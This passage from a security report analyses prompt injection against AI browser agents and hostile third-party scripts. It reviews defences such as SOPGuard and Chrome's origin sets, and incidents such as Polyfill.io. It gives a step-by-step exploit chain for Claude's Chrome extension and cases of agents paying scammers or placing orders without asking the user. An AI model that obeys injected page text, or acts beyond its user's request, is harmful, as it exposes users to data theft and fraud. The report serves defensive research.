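The same paper proposes a defence called SOPGuard, which tracks where the agent's data came from. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with a label for the page's origin. When the agent produces something new from that text, such as a summary, the new text inherits the label. Text from several sites can carry several labels. Let Oₓ be the set of labels on a piece of text x, and let o(w) be the origin of the page w where the agent is about to write it. SOPGuard pauses the agent and asks the user if

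there is an origin o in Oₓ such that o ≠ o(w).

The hard part is identifying which earlier data a new text came from. SOPGuard uses the agent's own model to do this, because attaching the label of every site visited so far would interrupt almost every task that involved more than one site. Wang and colleagues compared the model's answers with labels assigned by people, using a score that is 1 when the two sets match exactly. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3, the average score was at least 0.955, even with data from ten origins. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored lower.

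With SOPGuard added, BrowserOS had no violations on the benchmark. It took 2% to 6% longer to finish tasks and completed them about as well as before. SOPGuard also works without recognising the injection, which is an advantage because none of the five injection detectors the researchers tried had both few misses and few false alarms.

Still, the attacker is trying to mislead the same model that assigns the labels. Wang and colleagues tested injections that also tried to make the model treat the stolen text as coming from the sink page. Refined versions raised the violation rate slightly and took many more attempts to produce. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may be possible.

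SOPGuard's protection also depends on how the user answers its pop-ups. In the headphone example, it would interrupt when the agent typed the model name from the receipt into the shop's search box, which the user wants. It would interrupt again when the agent typed other emails into the delivery notes. The pop-up Wang and colleagues describe names the two origins, which would be the same both times. By the paper's definition, a transfer the user approves is not a violation, so the count of zero violations doesn't measure how often people would approve a theft. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which users often missed or ignored security warnings.

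Trail of Bits proposes a blunter rule that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. The browser lists every origin whose content has entered the chat. If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. If it contains one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin. If it contains two or more, the agent may not send any requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model. The rule would prevent the emails from being stolen, but it would also prevent the purchase, since the agent has to read both the receipt and the shop's page.

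### What else an agent carries

Other sites' pages are only part of what an agent can expose. Trail of Bits divides a browser with a built-in agent into four trust zones, meaning areas between which data should not move freely:

- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's local state;
- third-party servers, mainly those that run the language model;
- browsing origins, the separate websites with the user's private data on each;
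- the external network, which includes attackers' sites and untrusted documents.

Every tool the agent has moves data between zones. Fetching a page brings outside text into the chat, and that text may contain an injection. Reading an account page brings private data into the chat and, if another company runs the model, onto that company's servers. Opening a web address sends out any data the address contains. An attacker can chain these movements, as in the theft of the emails.

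Trail of Bits demonstrated such chains on several products, which it does not name because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. In one, an agent leaked a user's location by searching for nearby restaurants and passing on the city that appeared most often in the results. Limiting which sites an agent could contact did not always help, because even a failed address lookup could reveal data to someone watching the network. Wang and colleagues describe SOPGuard as checking text that the agent types into pages, so leaks through web addresses would need a separate check.

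An attack can also harm the user without stealing data. Trail of Bits got an agent to log the user in to an attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information. It also got an agent to add sites to the user's browsing history.

Chat history and memory can extend an attack beyond the visit. Near the end of the Washington tests, Comet could list animals from pages it had read earlier on different sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest that a fake bank page could leave a false phone number in an agent's memory, which the agent might later give the user as the bank's real number. This requires only that the agent read the page, without any injection. A script on an honest shop's page could do the same with a false customer support number.

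Agents also keep data on the user's computer, such as saved chats and the keys to paid model services. Lee, Keum and colleagues (2026), in *Site Isolation is Dead*, found ways to misuse agents or take such data in all nine systems they examined, two open-source browsers and seven extensions. Their attacker must first exploit a memory bug to take over the browser process that displays the page, which an ordinary third-party script cannot do. But such bugs appear regularly in Chrome, and Trail of Bits notes that many browsers with built-in agents get Chrome's security fixes weeks or months late.

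### Chrome's origin limits

Google has published the most detailed design for restricting what an agent can do. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) assumes that a model that reads web pages is inherently vulnerable to injection. The design therefore puts several checks outside the planner, the model that reads pages and chooses actions.

Chrome limits an agent's reach mainly through two Agent Origin Sets, which it keeps for each task. The agent may read from origins in the read-only set, and may both read from and act on origins in the read-writable set. When the planner tries to use a new origin, a gating function checks whether it is relevant to the task. The gating function receives no web content, so text on a page cannot reach it directly. If a frame's origin is in neither set, Chrome withholds the frame's content from the model. If the advertisement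 on the headphone page came from such an origin, the agent would never see it.

Another model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action before Chrome carries it out. It receives information about the proposed action but no unfiltered page content, and it rejects actions that do not serve the user's goal. The planner can then try something else or, after repeated rejections, return control to the user. A fixed check blocks any web address the model writes unless it is a known public one, which prevents much of the leakage that Trail of Bits found.

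Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking sites, or signs in with a saved password. The agent is meant to stop before it makes a purchase or payment or sends a message.

Google did not ship all of this at first. Parker wrote in December 2025 that the initial version tracked only the read-writable set, and did not spell out what that meant for reading. The Washington results suggest that reading was fairly open, since Chrome with Gemini read a frame from another origin. (The gate might have judged the frame relevant, however, as the question was about the page that contained it.)

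The agent feature, auto browse, launched on 28 January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). In April, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that the team was tuning the defences based on real use. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the critic, the restriction to relevant origins and the user's approval of high-stakes actions. Neither Bawa nor Berschadski mentions a separate read-only set, so it is unclear whether Chrome now enforces one.

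### Inside a permitted origin

The table applies the full design, with both sets in force, to a hostile script in the shop's page.

| What the script attempts | Main limit in Chrome's design | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Send the agent to an email account the task doesn't need | The gating function | Blocked, if the gate judges relevance correctly |
| Get other emails from an account the task does need | The critic | Uncertain |
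| Show a false price or swap a button | Confirmation before the purchase | Works unless the user notices |
| Leave a false phone number in the agent's memory | None that Parker describes | Works if the agent keeps it |

The user in the example asked the agent to consult a receipt, so the email service is a permitted source, the shop is a permitted destination, and the sets allow data to pass from one to the other. If the user had asked only for a pair of headphones, the email service would be irrelevant and the gate should keep the agent away from it. The sets limit which sites the agent may use, but not which emails it may read or what it may copy. The critic could still reject the transfer, since old emails do not belong in the delivery notes. Parker does not say how much of the text the critic sees when an agent is about to type.

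The origin limits do not protect against the script within the shop's page, because Chrome treats anything the script writes there as the shop's own content. A threat model that excludes such scripts therefore also misses a possible route to the user's other accounts. The user may not notice a false price at the confirmation step, because the script can also change the total on the shop's page.

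## Have scripts been used against agents in practice?

Attackers have taken over third-party scripts to rob and mislead people, and scammers, pranksters and ordinary site owners have written instructions for AI agents into their own pages. The main public reports on these two practices describe no confirmed case of someone taking over a third-party script to target agents specifically. The closest example is a flaw in Claude's extension for Chrome, which researchers found and the extension's maker fixed.

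### The Polyfill.io takeover

A polyfill is a piece of code that gives an older browser a feature it lacks. From 2014, a free service at Polyfill.io supplied polyfills through a single script tag and chose which ones to send based on each browser's request. In February 2024, Funnull, a Chinese-run content delivery company, bought the domain and the code repository. Sites kept loading the script without changing anything. By June it was sending some of their visitors to a sports betting site, as the security company Sansec revealed in *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024).

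The figure of 100,000 is probably much too low. According to cside's *Web Supply Chain Attack Explained* (2026), it was the default limit on results in the search tool that researchers used, and a search without the limit found more than 490,000 sites. Censys' *Polyfill.io Supply Chain Attack* (2024) counted 384,773 hosts that still referred to the service on 2 July, five days after the registrar suspended the domain. These figures don't measure how many people the script redirected.

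The sample of the script that Sansec published targeted only phones and tablets. On those devices, it selected everyone who had followed a link from another site. Most other mobile visitors had a 10% chance of being selected at most hours, 15% between 2 and 4 a.m. and 20% between 4 and 7 a.m. The script skipped anyone with a site administrator's cookie. If it found an analytics service on the page, it waited two seconds, presumably to stay out of the statistics. According to cside, it also redirected each device or network address only once, so a visitor who reloaded the page would find nothing wrong.

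Some of the selection happened on the server. *JavaScript Polyfill Supply Chain Attack* (2024), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WA SOC), describes a server that added the malicious code only for visitors who met its criteria. Polyfill.io had always sent different code to different browsers, so a difference between two copies was not suspicious in itself.

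These rules would have excluded most browser agents, which usually run in desktop browsers. But an attacker could replace the test for a phone with a test for an automated browser, using signs like those in the FP-Agent study. Analysts found only redirects in the code they recovered from Polyfill.io, but cside points out that a version made for a few chosen visitors might never have appeared in a public scan.

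### The npm compromise

On 8 September 2025, attackers got malicious code into websites' own files through npm, the public registry from which developers take ready-made JavaScript packages. According to Cycode's *npm debug / chalk supply-chain attack*, they posed as npm's support service to trick a developer who maintained popular packages there. They then published altered versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion weekly downloads.

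The altered code ran in the browsers of people who visited affected sites. It intercepted the functions that send web requests and communicate with cryptocurrency wallets, and replaced the payee's address with one the attackers controlled, while the screen could still look normal. In eSecurity Planet's *Billion-Download npm Packages Hijacked in Crypto-Stealing Attack*, researchers at the security firm Aikido describe the code as simultaneously changing what the page showed, the requests it sent, and what the user's programs "believe they are signing".

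Aikido detected the attack within five minutes and disclosed it within the hour, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk* reports that the packages were available for roughly two hours. A site could pass the code on to visitors only if its developers had built it with one of the bad versions, which they could obtain only during those two hours. The download figure is therefore a poor measure of the harm.

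Nothing in these accounts suggests that the code looked for agents, but an agent making a cryptocurrency payment through an affected site would still have sent the money to the wrong address, as a person would. The agent would have chosen the right action, but the code would have redirected the payment, as with the swapped button on the headphone page. Some agents may already have encountered ordinary malicious scripts this way without anyone recording that the visitor was an agent.

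The same kind of attack happened in 2026, when a compromised component added wallet-draining code to the website of Polymarket, a betting market. The loss was $3 million, according to cside.

### Instructions planted for agents

Between March and July 2026, several research teams published findings on prompt injection in live websites. The largest study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), used Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Google searched the same archive. Unit 42 of Palo Alto Networks used data from its own security monitoring, as did the security company Forcepoint in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two scams.

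| Source | How it found the pages | How many | How the text was delivered | Whether an agent obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Searched 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 phrases, added results from two search engines for internet servers, then checked matches | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages | Server headers and page markup, about 70% of it in parts that browsers don't display | In up to 8% of laboratory trials |
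| Google | Searched for common phrases, sorted the matches with Gemini, then checked by hand | No total | Mostly static pages | Not tested |
| Unit 42 | Its own monitoring data | 12 cases and a scam advertisement | Mostly page text and markup; scripts in two cases | No confirmed success |
| Sewani | Four trigger phrases in Forcepoint's monitoring data | 10 pages | Page markup | Not tested |
| Zscaler | Not stated | Two campaigns, 11 domains | Hidden text and metadata on the scammers' own pages | 4 of 26 models paid in a sandbox |

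The counts overlap. Unit 42 and Sewani both list a site that tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both list a page selling "prototype" running shoes that appear not to exist. Injections also remain rare. Khodayari and colleagues found them on 285 of 24.8 million hosts in Common Crawl, or about one in 87,000.

The sites' own operators accounted for 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that sites host for others, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in users' comments and similar posts. The study had no category for text that third-party scripts add.

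Many of these operators seem to be defending their sites from AI or mocking it. The most common wording tells a model to return random numbers. Thousands of other injections forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, or try to make bots reveal themselves. Only 13 of the 15,387 tried to extract data. Sewani calls such injections "actively weaponized", but one of the ten examples asks for a poem about corn. Google is more cautious, reporting mostly experiments and pranks and few advanced attacks. It also found 32% more injections in its malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025.

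### Did any agent obey?

Zscaler comes closest to showing a real scam working on an agent. In one of the two campaigns it describes, a page posing as documentation for a Python library told agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error. The instruction was in text positioned off the screen and in JSON-LD, a format that describes a page to search engines. Human readers could also see the page's options to pay by card or cryptocurrency.

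Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, then ran it with 26 models. Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro paid, though the money wasn't real. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, which Zscaler's evidence does not support.

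The other campaign used a copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text labeling the copy as the authoritative version. No model accepted the copy when Zscaler also supplied the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the copy when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone.

Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials to test injections on 13 models that were summarising pages. Compliance with the injected instructions reached 8% among smaller models given plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. These low rates are only limited reassurance, because most of the injections were crude, and refined ones succeeded far more often in the SOPBench tests.

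### Injections delivered by scripts

Of the pages Unit 42 found, two used scripts to deliver their instructions. One had a JavaScript file with instructions for agents to take out a paid subscription for the user. The file came from the site's own address, so nothing suggests that a supplier added it.

The other page was a scam advertisement for "military glasses". It contained 24 separate injection attempts, which instructed AI ad-review systems to approve the page. One attempt stored its instruction in encoded form. After the page had loaded and a delay had passed, a script decoded the instruction and added it to the page out of sight. A scanner that read only the original HTML would have missed the instruction, and one that ran the page but stopped too soon might have missed it too. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against a working ad-review system.

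This page belonged to an advertiser, unlike the headphone page, which only carries an advertisement. But a compromised chat or testing script could use the same technique on an honest shop's page, where the agent would have more reason to trust the result.

### The CAPTCHA that could give Claude orders

The flaw in Claude's Chrome extension connected third-party code to an agent more directly. The extension accepted certain messages from web pages. One type, meant for demonstrations to new users, contained a prompt that Claude would carry out as if the user had typed it. The extension accepted this message from any subdomain of claude.ai, including one that hosted a CAPTCHA from another company, Arkose Labs.

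Koi Security found an old version of the CAPTCHA still online, with a flaw that let other sites run code in it. An attack would have worked as follows:

1. The user visits the attacker's page, which loads the old CAPTCHA in an invisible frame.
2. The page sends the frame a message with code hidden in the text that the CAPTCHA is supposed to display.
3. The CAPTCHA doesn't check who sent the message, and runs the code.
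4. The code now has the origin of a claude.ai subdomain, so the extension accepts a prompt from it.
5. Claude follows the prompt as the user's own request.

The user didn't have to click anything. In a demonstration, Koi used the flaw to steal a token that gave lasting access to a Google account, including its email and files. The extension had more than three million users.

Koi reported the flaw to Anthropic on 26 December 2025. On 15 January 2026, Anthropic changed the extension to accept these messages only from claude.ai itself. People with older versions were still exposed, so Koi also reported the CAPTCHA's flaw to Arkose Labs, which fixed it on 19 February. The findings became public in March, when The Hacker News (2026) covered them. Koi did not mention any abuse by anyone else.

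The same-origin policy did not fail here. The CAPTCHA's code had its subdomain's authority, as the web's rules provide, and the extension gave every claude.ai subdomain the right to instruct the agent. As Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, puts it, third-party code on a company's subdomain "inherits your domain's trust". (Borah works for a company that sells security for agents.)

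This case differs from an attack through the shop's chat script because Arkose Labs had supplied a faulty component, which a separate attacker would have exploited. The prompt also reached Claude through the extension's message channel, so a defence that looks for suspicious text in web pages would have missed it.

One case in Chen and colleagues' survey also partly resembles the use of a script against agents. An intermediary changed a news publisher's page only for agents, adding a bank's sponsored text. But the text was already in the server's response, not added by a script, and a sponsored message is not necessarily an attack. The survey also cites reports from 2026 of sites that served a defamatory biography and decoy pages only to AI systems. Apart from such cases, the evidence of scripts misleading agents comes from laboratories, as do the known attacks on WebMCP.

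### How much the lack of reports shows

Security companies have a commercial reason to publicise a script that attacks agents, and several are looking for prompt injections. Yet when the security company cside updated its list of notable script compromises in September 2026, the list included none aimed at agents. This is some evidence that such attacks are not common. Attackers may also have had little reason to try them, since a script on a payment page can steal card details directly from people, as in the Ticketmaster breach.

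But the large searches could hardly have found this kind of attack. Common Crawl stores what servers send and doesn't run the pages' scripts, so its archive doesn't include text that third-party scripts add in the browser. Khodayari and colleagues opened some pages in a browser, but only to judge whether text they had already found was meant for AI agents and whether people could see it. A phrase search would also miss a false price, even if the archive contained it.

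Attacks that target only some visitors can also escape public attention for a long time. In June 2023, a user of a Chinese developers' forum warned that another script host, bootcss.com, was sending malicious code only to certain mobile visitors. Censys found that the warning described a function with the same name as one in the Polyfill.io code, and that bootcss.com and Polyfill.io shared an account at the network company Cloudflare. Sansec's report came a year after the warning, even though victims could see a betting site appear on their phones.

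An agent's user is less able to notice a false page than a search engine's user. Chen and colleagues note that when spammers showed search engines a false page, the person who clicked on the result could discover the deception. An agent reads the page itself and gives its user only an answer. If the answer is wrong, the user may well blame the model.

The usual records don't help much either. A misled agent works in the user's own session, so, as Borah points out, no unusual login sets off an alarm. Borah recommends logging every prompt, every tool call and everything the tools return. Even these logs would not show which script wrote a false price. An investigator would also need the exact code that the script's supplier sent during that visit, which may differ from what it sent the next visitor.

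The lack of reports is therefore better evidence against frequent attacks than against rare ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each campaign had a 20% chance of being reported. If one campaign had taken place, there would be an 80% chance of no report, so the lack of reports would reduce the odds of one campaign, rather than none, by only a fifth. If ten independent campaigns had taken place, the chance that none was reported would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

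## Should third-party scripts be inside an agent's threat model?

Designers of defences for browser agents have to decide whether to plan for a hostile third-party script before anyone has reported one. Most research defences leave out hostile scripts that run directly in a site's page, mainly because such scripts could do their damage without the agent. That reasoning holds for harm within the page, such as stealing an address the user types there, but not for harm that depends on the agent's access to things outside the page, such as the user's email.

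### Where designers draw the line

Zverev and colleagues exclude cross-site scripting from SPIDES's threat model because it attacks the website, not the agent, and because browsers and sites have mature defences against it. They don't list suppliers' scripts among the excluded attacks, but when discussing limitations they mention supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker gets in through a supplier, as at Polyfill.io. SPIDES relies on labels that site operators write into the DOM, and a script can rewrite the DOM. The researchers acknowledge that a supply-chain attack would undermine SPIDES, and call it "an orthogonal problem" with its own defences.

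*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, an agent that writes its plan as a program before it reads any live page. The paper trusts the website's operator, the site's servers and the code behind its functions. The attackers it considers are commenters, reviewers, forum users, marketplace sellers and advertisers. It also excludes "outcome manipulation", in which an attacker changes the result of a task without adding new actions, and gives the example of a seller whose text gets the agent to buy a counterfeit. A false price on the headphones would presumably be excluded too, whoever wrote it.

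*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) uses a model to infer who wrote each part of a page, and restricts the agent accordingly. Its threat model covers advertisements and social media embeds, but assumes that any JavaScript from an attacker runs in a sandboxed frame. The paper excludes code that runs with the site's own authority as "classical XSS and out of scope" (XSS is cross-site scripting). This exclusion fits poorly with the paper's assumption that an attacker may work out the agent's task by tracking the user across the web, because many of the excluded scripts exist to do that tracking.

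As Parker describes it, Google's design for Chrome lists malicious sites, third-party content in frames and users' posts as sources of prompt injection, but not third-party scripts that run in the page itself.

Iqbal goes further, since INTACT treats everything third-party scripts write as untrusted. But INTACT uses monitoring code that runs in the page to identify the source of what is written, and Iqbal assumes that the page's scripts do not evade or tamper with this code. An attacker who writes a script to mislead agents would have good reason to try. Iqbal notes that moving the monitoring into the browser would remove the need for this assumption.

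INTACT's trust rules also have a gap. INTACT trusts whatever the first party's own server delivers, including a customer's review on the headphone page if the shop's server stores it. SPIDES treats the same review as untrusted if the shop labels it, but trusts an unlabelled notice from the chat script, which INTACT does not.

*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies WebMCP, the draft interface through which pages offer tools to agents. The attacker in its threat model is a compromised advertising package or analytics script on a legitimate site. The script can run any code in the page and load before or after the site's own scripts. Every script on the page can add tools to the same list, so it would be hard to assess the interface without asking which scripts to trust.

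Simon Wijckmans, the founder of cside, makes the most direct argument for inclusion. In an article that goes on to recommend the monitoring cside sells, he advises sites with agent traffic to treat every third-party script as "part of the agent security boundary". These sites choose their scripts and can remove them, while an agent's maker has to cope with whatever scripts a site has chosen. A site could therefore follow his advice even if every agent's maker left scripts out of its threat model.

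The table shows which attackers each design covers.

| Design | A wholly hostile site | Users' posts | Framed content | A supplier's script in the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDES | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Baya | No | Yes | Yes, as advertisements | No |
| Prismata | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| INTACT | No | Only if a third party delivers them | Yes | What it writes, but not tampering with the monitoring |
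| WebMCP-Phalanx | No | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

### The case for leaving scripts out

None of these papers sets out the whole argument for exclusion, but their reasons combine into a strong one:

1. A script that runs directly in a page has the page's authority. It can read what the page holds and send requests in the user's session.
2. The script can therefore take directly whatever an attacker could gain by misleading the agent.
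3. Browsers and sites already have defences against hostile code in a page, and those defences protect people as well as agents.
4. No agent can repair a hostile site. A script that controls the page can falsify whatever the agent would check, including the labels or monitoring that a defence relies on.
5. A defence that promised to protect an agent from such a script would either break its promise or repeat work that others do better.

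The argument is correct for much ordinary crime. As Iqbal puts it, an attacker who can reach its goal with its own scripts "does not need the agent". Suppose the chat script is designed to steal a card number and the shop's own page contains the card form. The script can read the number as a person or an agent types it. Trying to talk the agent into revealing the number would only add a chance of failure, because the model might refuse.

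The question is whether that covers every goal. Let D be the set of harms a script can do directly, and A the set it can do by misleading a visiting agent. Excluding the script from the agent's threat model costs nothing only if

A ⊆ D.

One harm in A but not in D is enough to break the argument, although designers might still exclude the script for other reasons.

Iqbal's wording leaves room for such harms. INTACT covers attacks that the attacker cannot carry out alone. Stealing email through the shop's page is one, because the chat script cannot read the email by itself. But Iqbal later excludes every attack by a script that runs in the first party's page, on the grounds that the script can already read the page and act on it. That exclusion is sound within INTACT's scope, which is limited to attacks that involve a single page, but not for an agent that also has the user's inbox open.

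### What the script may lack

Disclosure of the user's data on other sites is the clearest example of a harm in A but not in D. The same-origin policy stops the shop's scripts from reading the user's email, but the SOPBench tests showed that text on one page can get agents to disclose data from another.

Trusting the shop's scripts can also weaken a defence meant to protect those other sites. SPIDES lets an agent type confidential data into another site's page without asking the user, if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision. That makes sense when the user has requested the transfer. But suppose the chat script adds a notice to a trusted shop's page asking for the user's bank balance, supposedly to check eligibility for credit. Unless the shop has labelled that part of the page, the notice counts as trusted. SPIDES's rules would then let the agent copy the balance from the bank's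 page into the shop's form without asking the user for approval.

A script also can't directly read the agent's memory or what it knows about the user, but it could trick the agent into disclosing that information. In the headphone example, the user told the agent about the £80 limit, which doesn't appear on the shop's page. A script could add a "price match" box for entering the most the customer would pay. If the agent typed 80, the script could set the displayed price just below that. The loss would be small, but the same trick could get the agent to disclose an illness or a travel date that the user had mentioned in the chat.

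A script cannot write directly to an agent's memory, but the agent may store false information that the script puts on the page, such as a wrong support number. Trail of Bits notes that planted information can influence decisions, and cside says an agent may copy a page's false statements into summaries or notes that other systems then use. The risk depends on the product. An agent that starts each task with an empty memory and a one-line request has little information to reveal and no memory in which to keep false information between tasks.

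Some actions also need the user's authority. Iqbal points out that web security depends on a person being behind each action. Browsers require a click or key press before they open a pop-up, and they ask the user before letting a site use the camera or location. A script cannot make these decisions for the user, but an agent controlling the browser may. Iqbal cites an experiment in which Comet was told to order an Apple Watch from a counterfeit Walmart site. Comet sometimes entered the user's stored payment and delivery details and placed the order without checking with the user. The whole store was fake, but a script on a real shop's page could present the same kind of form.

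This gap between what the script can do and what the agent can do varies from shop to shop. If the shop keeps the customer's card on file and accepts any order from a logged-in session, the script can place the order without the agent. If the agent must ask the user before making a payment, as Chrome's design requires, the script can't use the agent to pay without the user's approval.

Finally, a script can influence an agent's judgements without forging anything. Suppose the user asks which headphones to buy, and the script adds a sentence to the page claiming that a particular model is best for long flights. The shop's server receives no unusual request, and the user gets the recommendation from an assistant they trust. If the script ordered the headphones itself, the user would probably notice and complain, but if it misled the agent into buying a more expensive pair, the user would see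 an order they had asked for. An attacker whose script could place the order alone may therefore still prefer to go through the agent.

Still, this is the weakest reason for including scripts. The same sentence could mislead a person, and designers exclude this kind of influence even by attackers they do cover. Chow and colleagues exclude outcome manipulation by anyone, and Villa and Tan regard fake reviews as a moderation problem that predates web agents. A defence that cannot stop false reviews from misleading an agent can't be expected to stop false text from a script.

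### Whether web defences already cover it

Most of the papers that exclude hostile scripts do so under the heading of cross-site scripting, which blurs the distinction between code an attacker gets into a page and code the page's owner chose to run. The owner of the headphone shop chose the chat script, so defences that block uninvited code don't apply to it, and the shop's policy on which scripts may load will normally allow it. cside points out that an approved script stays approved after someone compromises its supplier. For example, some sites kept loading Polyfill.io's code after the sale.

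Zverev and colleagues are right that some defences address third-party scripts that a site chooses to include. But SPIDES and Prismata assume that sites have put good defences in place, and Iqbal observes that sites adopt even established mechanisms "slowly and incompletely". Prismata also assumes that advertisements are sandboxed, but many load through a script that the page includes directly. Changes to the page are not a reliable sign of an attack either, since Iqbal found third-party scripts altering the site's own elements on about two thirds of the pages in his crawl.

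Users have no practical way to check the assumption. SPIDES asks them to keep a list of sites whose operators they trust, and Zverev and colleagues suggest starting it from public reputation databases. But a good reputation is much stronger evidence about a shop than about the company that supplies its chat widget, or the companies whose code that widget loads.

Trusting a site's code means trusting all of its suppliers, which is a stronger assumption than it may seem. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier independently has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year. A shop with 20 suppliers then has a chance of 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, of running compromised code that year. If the sites an agent visits have 200 different suppliers between them, a designer who trusts those sites is relying on all 200, and the chance that at least one is compromised is about 18%. The agent's own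 risk would be lower, because the attacker would also have to target agents and the agent would have to visit while the compromised code was being served.

Web defences also serve a different purpose, which is to keep code from reading or changing what it shouldn't. None of them checks whether a sentence on the page might send an agent to the user's inbox. Villa and Tan make this point about customers' comments and advertisements, whose text still reaches the agent after filters and frames have dealt with any code. The same reasoning applies to text that a script writes, so it is odd that Villa and Tan leave the script to defences they have just found inadequate.

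The site is the best place to stop a hostile script altogether. Removing a hostile chat script from a shop's checkout page protects every visitor there, including those whose agents have no defences. Because web defences exist, agents' makers have good reason to leave that job to sites, but they can't assume that every shop has done it.

### What an agent can do on a hostile page

An agent has no remedy for false facts about the shop's own goods. If the script changes £95 to £79 everywhere, the page no longer contains the correct price for comparison. The script can also attack the defence itself. It could remove the "untrusted" label from a review that SPIDES would otherwise hide, or interfere with INTACT's record of who wrote what.

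Yet some of the same designers already plan for entirely hostile pages. One of SPIDES's attackers runs a whole website, and Chrome's list starts with malicious sites. SPIDES ignores the labels on any site outside the user's trusted list and treats all of its content as untrusted, so an agent can have some protection on a page it doesn't trust. A compromised script is harder to handle because it writes to a page that the agent does trust.

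Distrusting every shop would remove that advantage but make the agent much less useful. Any purchase depends on information on the shop's page, so the user would have to approve many more steps. SPIDES in its current form couldn't adopt this policy, because it assumes users have accounts only on trusted sites.

A more workable rule would trust the shop only about its own business. The shop's page could influence which headphones the agent buys there, within the user's limit. It could not lead the agent to open another account, move data out of one or save a lasting fact about another company. The agent wouldn't need to know whether the shop or the chat script wrote a sentence, because the same limits would apply to both. Chrome's origin sets and SOPGuard already work partly this way. The rule is hardest to apply when a task needs both sites, such as finding a receipt in the user's email and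 reordering the headphones, because something has to judge how much data may pass between them.

An agent's threat model should include the danger a hostile script poses to the user's other sites, the agent's memory and any action that needs the user's approval. It can reasonably leave out the theft of data already on the page and false claims about the shop's goods, because the agent adds little to the risk of theft and can do little about false claims. A designer who leaves these out should say so next to the results, since a reader could easily take "blocks all attacks" to include them.

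### What browser extensions add

A browser extension often has more power than a third-party script, because it can run on many sites. A demonstration called BragJack suggests that the agent is useful even to an attacker who controls an extension.

The security company Forever Security built an extension that took control of AI features in five products: Gemini Live in Chrome, Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), each assistant has one part on its maker's servers, which sends commands, and another in the browser, which carries them out and can, for example, view the screen, open files and take actions. The part in the browser accepts commands only from a particular trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome.

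The extension used two common permissions. One let it change web pages, as ad blockers do, and the other let it alter the browser's network traffic. With both, it could insert its own code into the trusted page and send the assistant instructions that appeared to come from the vendor. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* reports that the researchers call this "Prompt Forcing" (Trent, 2026). The extension supplied the agent's entire instructions, whereas ordinary prompt injection has to redirect a model that is already working for someone else.

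The attack gave the extension new powers. It could direct the agent in every product except Chrome. In Chrome and Comet it could read files on the user's computer and take screenshots, and in Chrome it could also turn on the camera and microphone. In one demonstration, the attack made an agent summarise the user's emails and send them out. This is weaker evidence of new powers, because an extension allowed to change the email page could probably have read the messages there. Access to local files is stronger evidence, because an extension is supposed to change web pages, not control the browser. Unit 42's analysis of browsers with built-in AI explains more generally that a highly privileged assistant may let an attacker issue commands to the core of the browser.

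BragJack was a demonstration, and it required the user to have the attacker's extension installed. Google fixed the Chrome flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, in January 2026, eight months before the combined findings appeared. Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw, rated 4.2, in July. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no public vulnerability number and rest on Forever Security's account, although it reports payments for all five, from $600 for Claude to $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet. The problem extends beyond this one technique. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reports a flaw that let "any" other plugin hijack the assistant.

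Researchers who study websites' scripts still have sound reasons to leave out browser extensions. Lee and colleagues, whose attacker in WebMCP-Phalanx is a compromised script, point out that an extension runs in an "isolated world", separate from the page's own code and with different privileges. Their reasoning about scripts that share an origin therefore doesn't apply to extensions. INTACT's monitoring also doesn't yet cover what extensions write. An online shop doesn't choose its users' extensions and can't remove them, but browser makers can restrict what extensions may do to an assistant's trusted page.

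A third-party script on the headphone page could not carry out BragJack, because the assistant's trusted page has a different origin. The script could attempt something similar if the trusted page loaded it. The CAPTCHA flaw in Claude's extension came close to this, since another company's code ran on a subdomain that was allowed to give Claude instructions. For pages like these, the argument for excluding third-party scripts from the threat model fails, because a script there gains control of the agent, which it could not get from the page's own data, and the agent's maker decides which scripts the page loads.

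### Who can defend against each attacker

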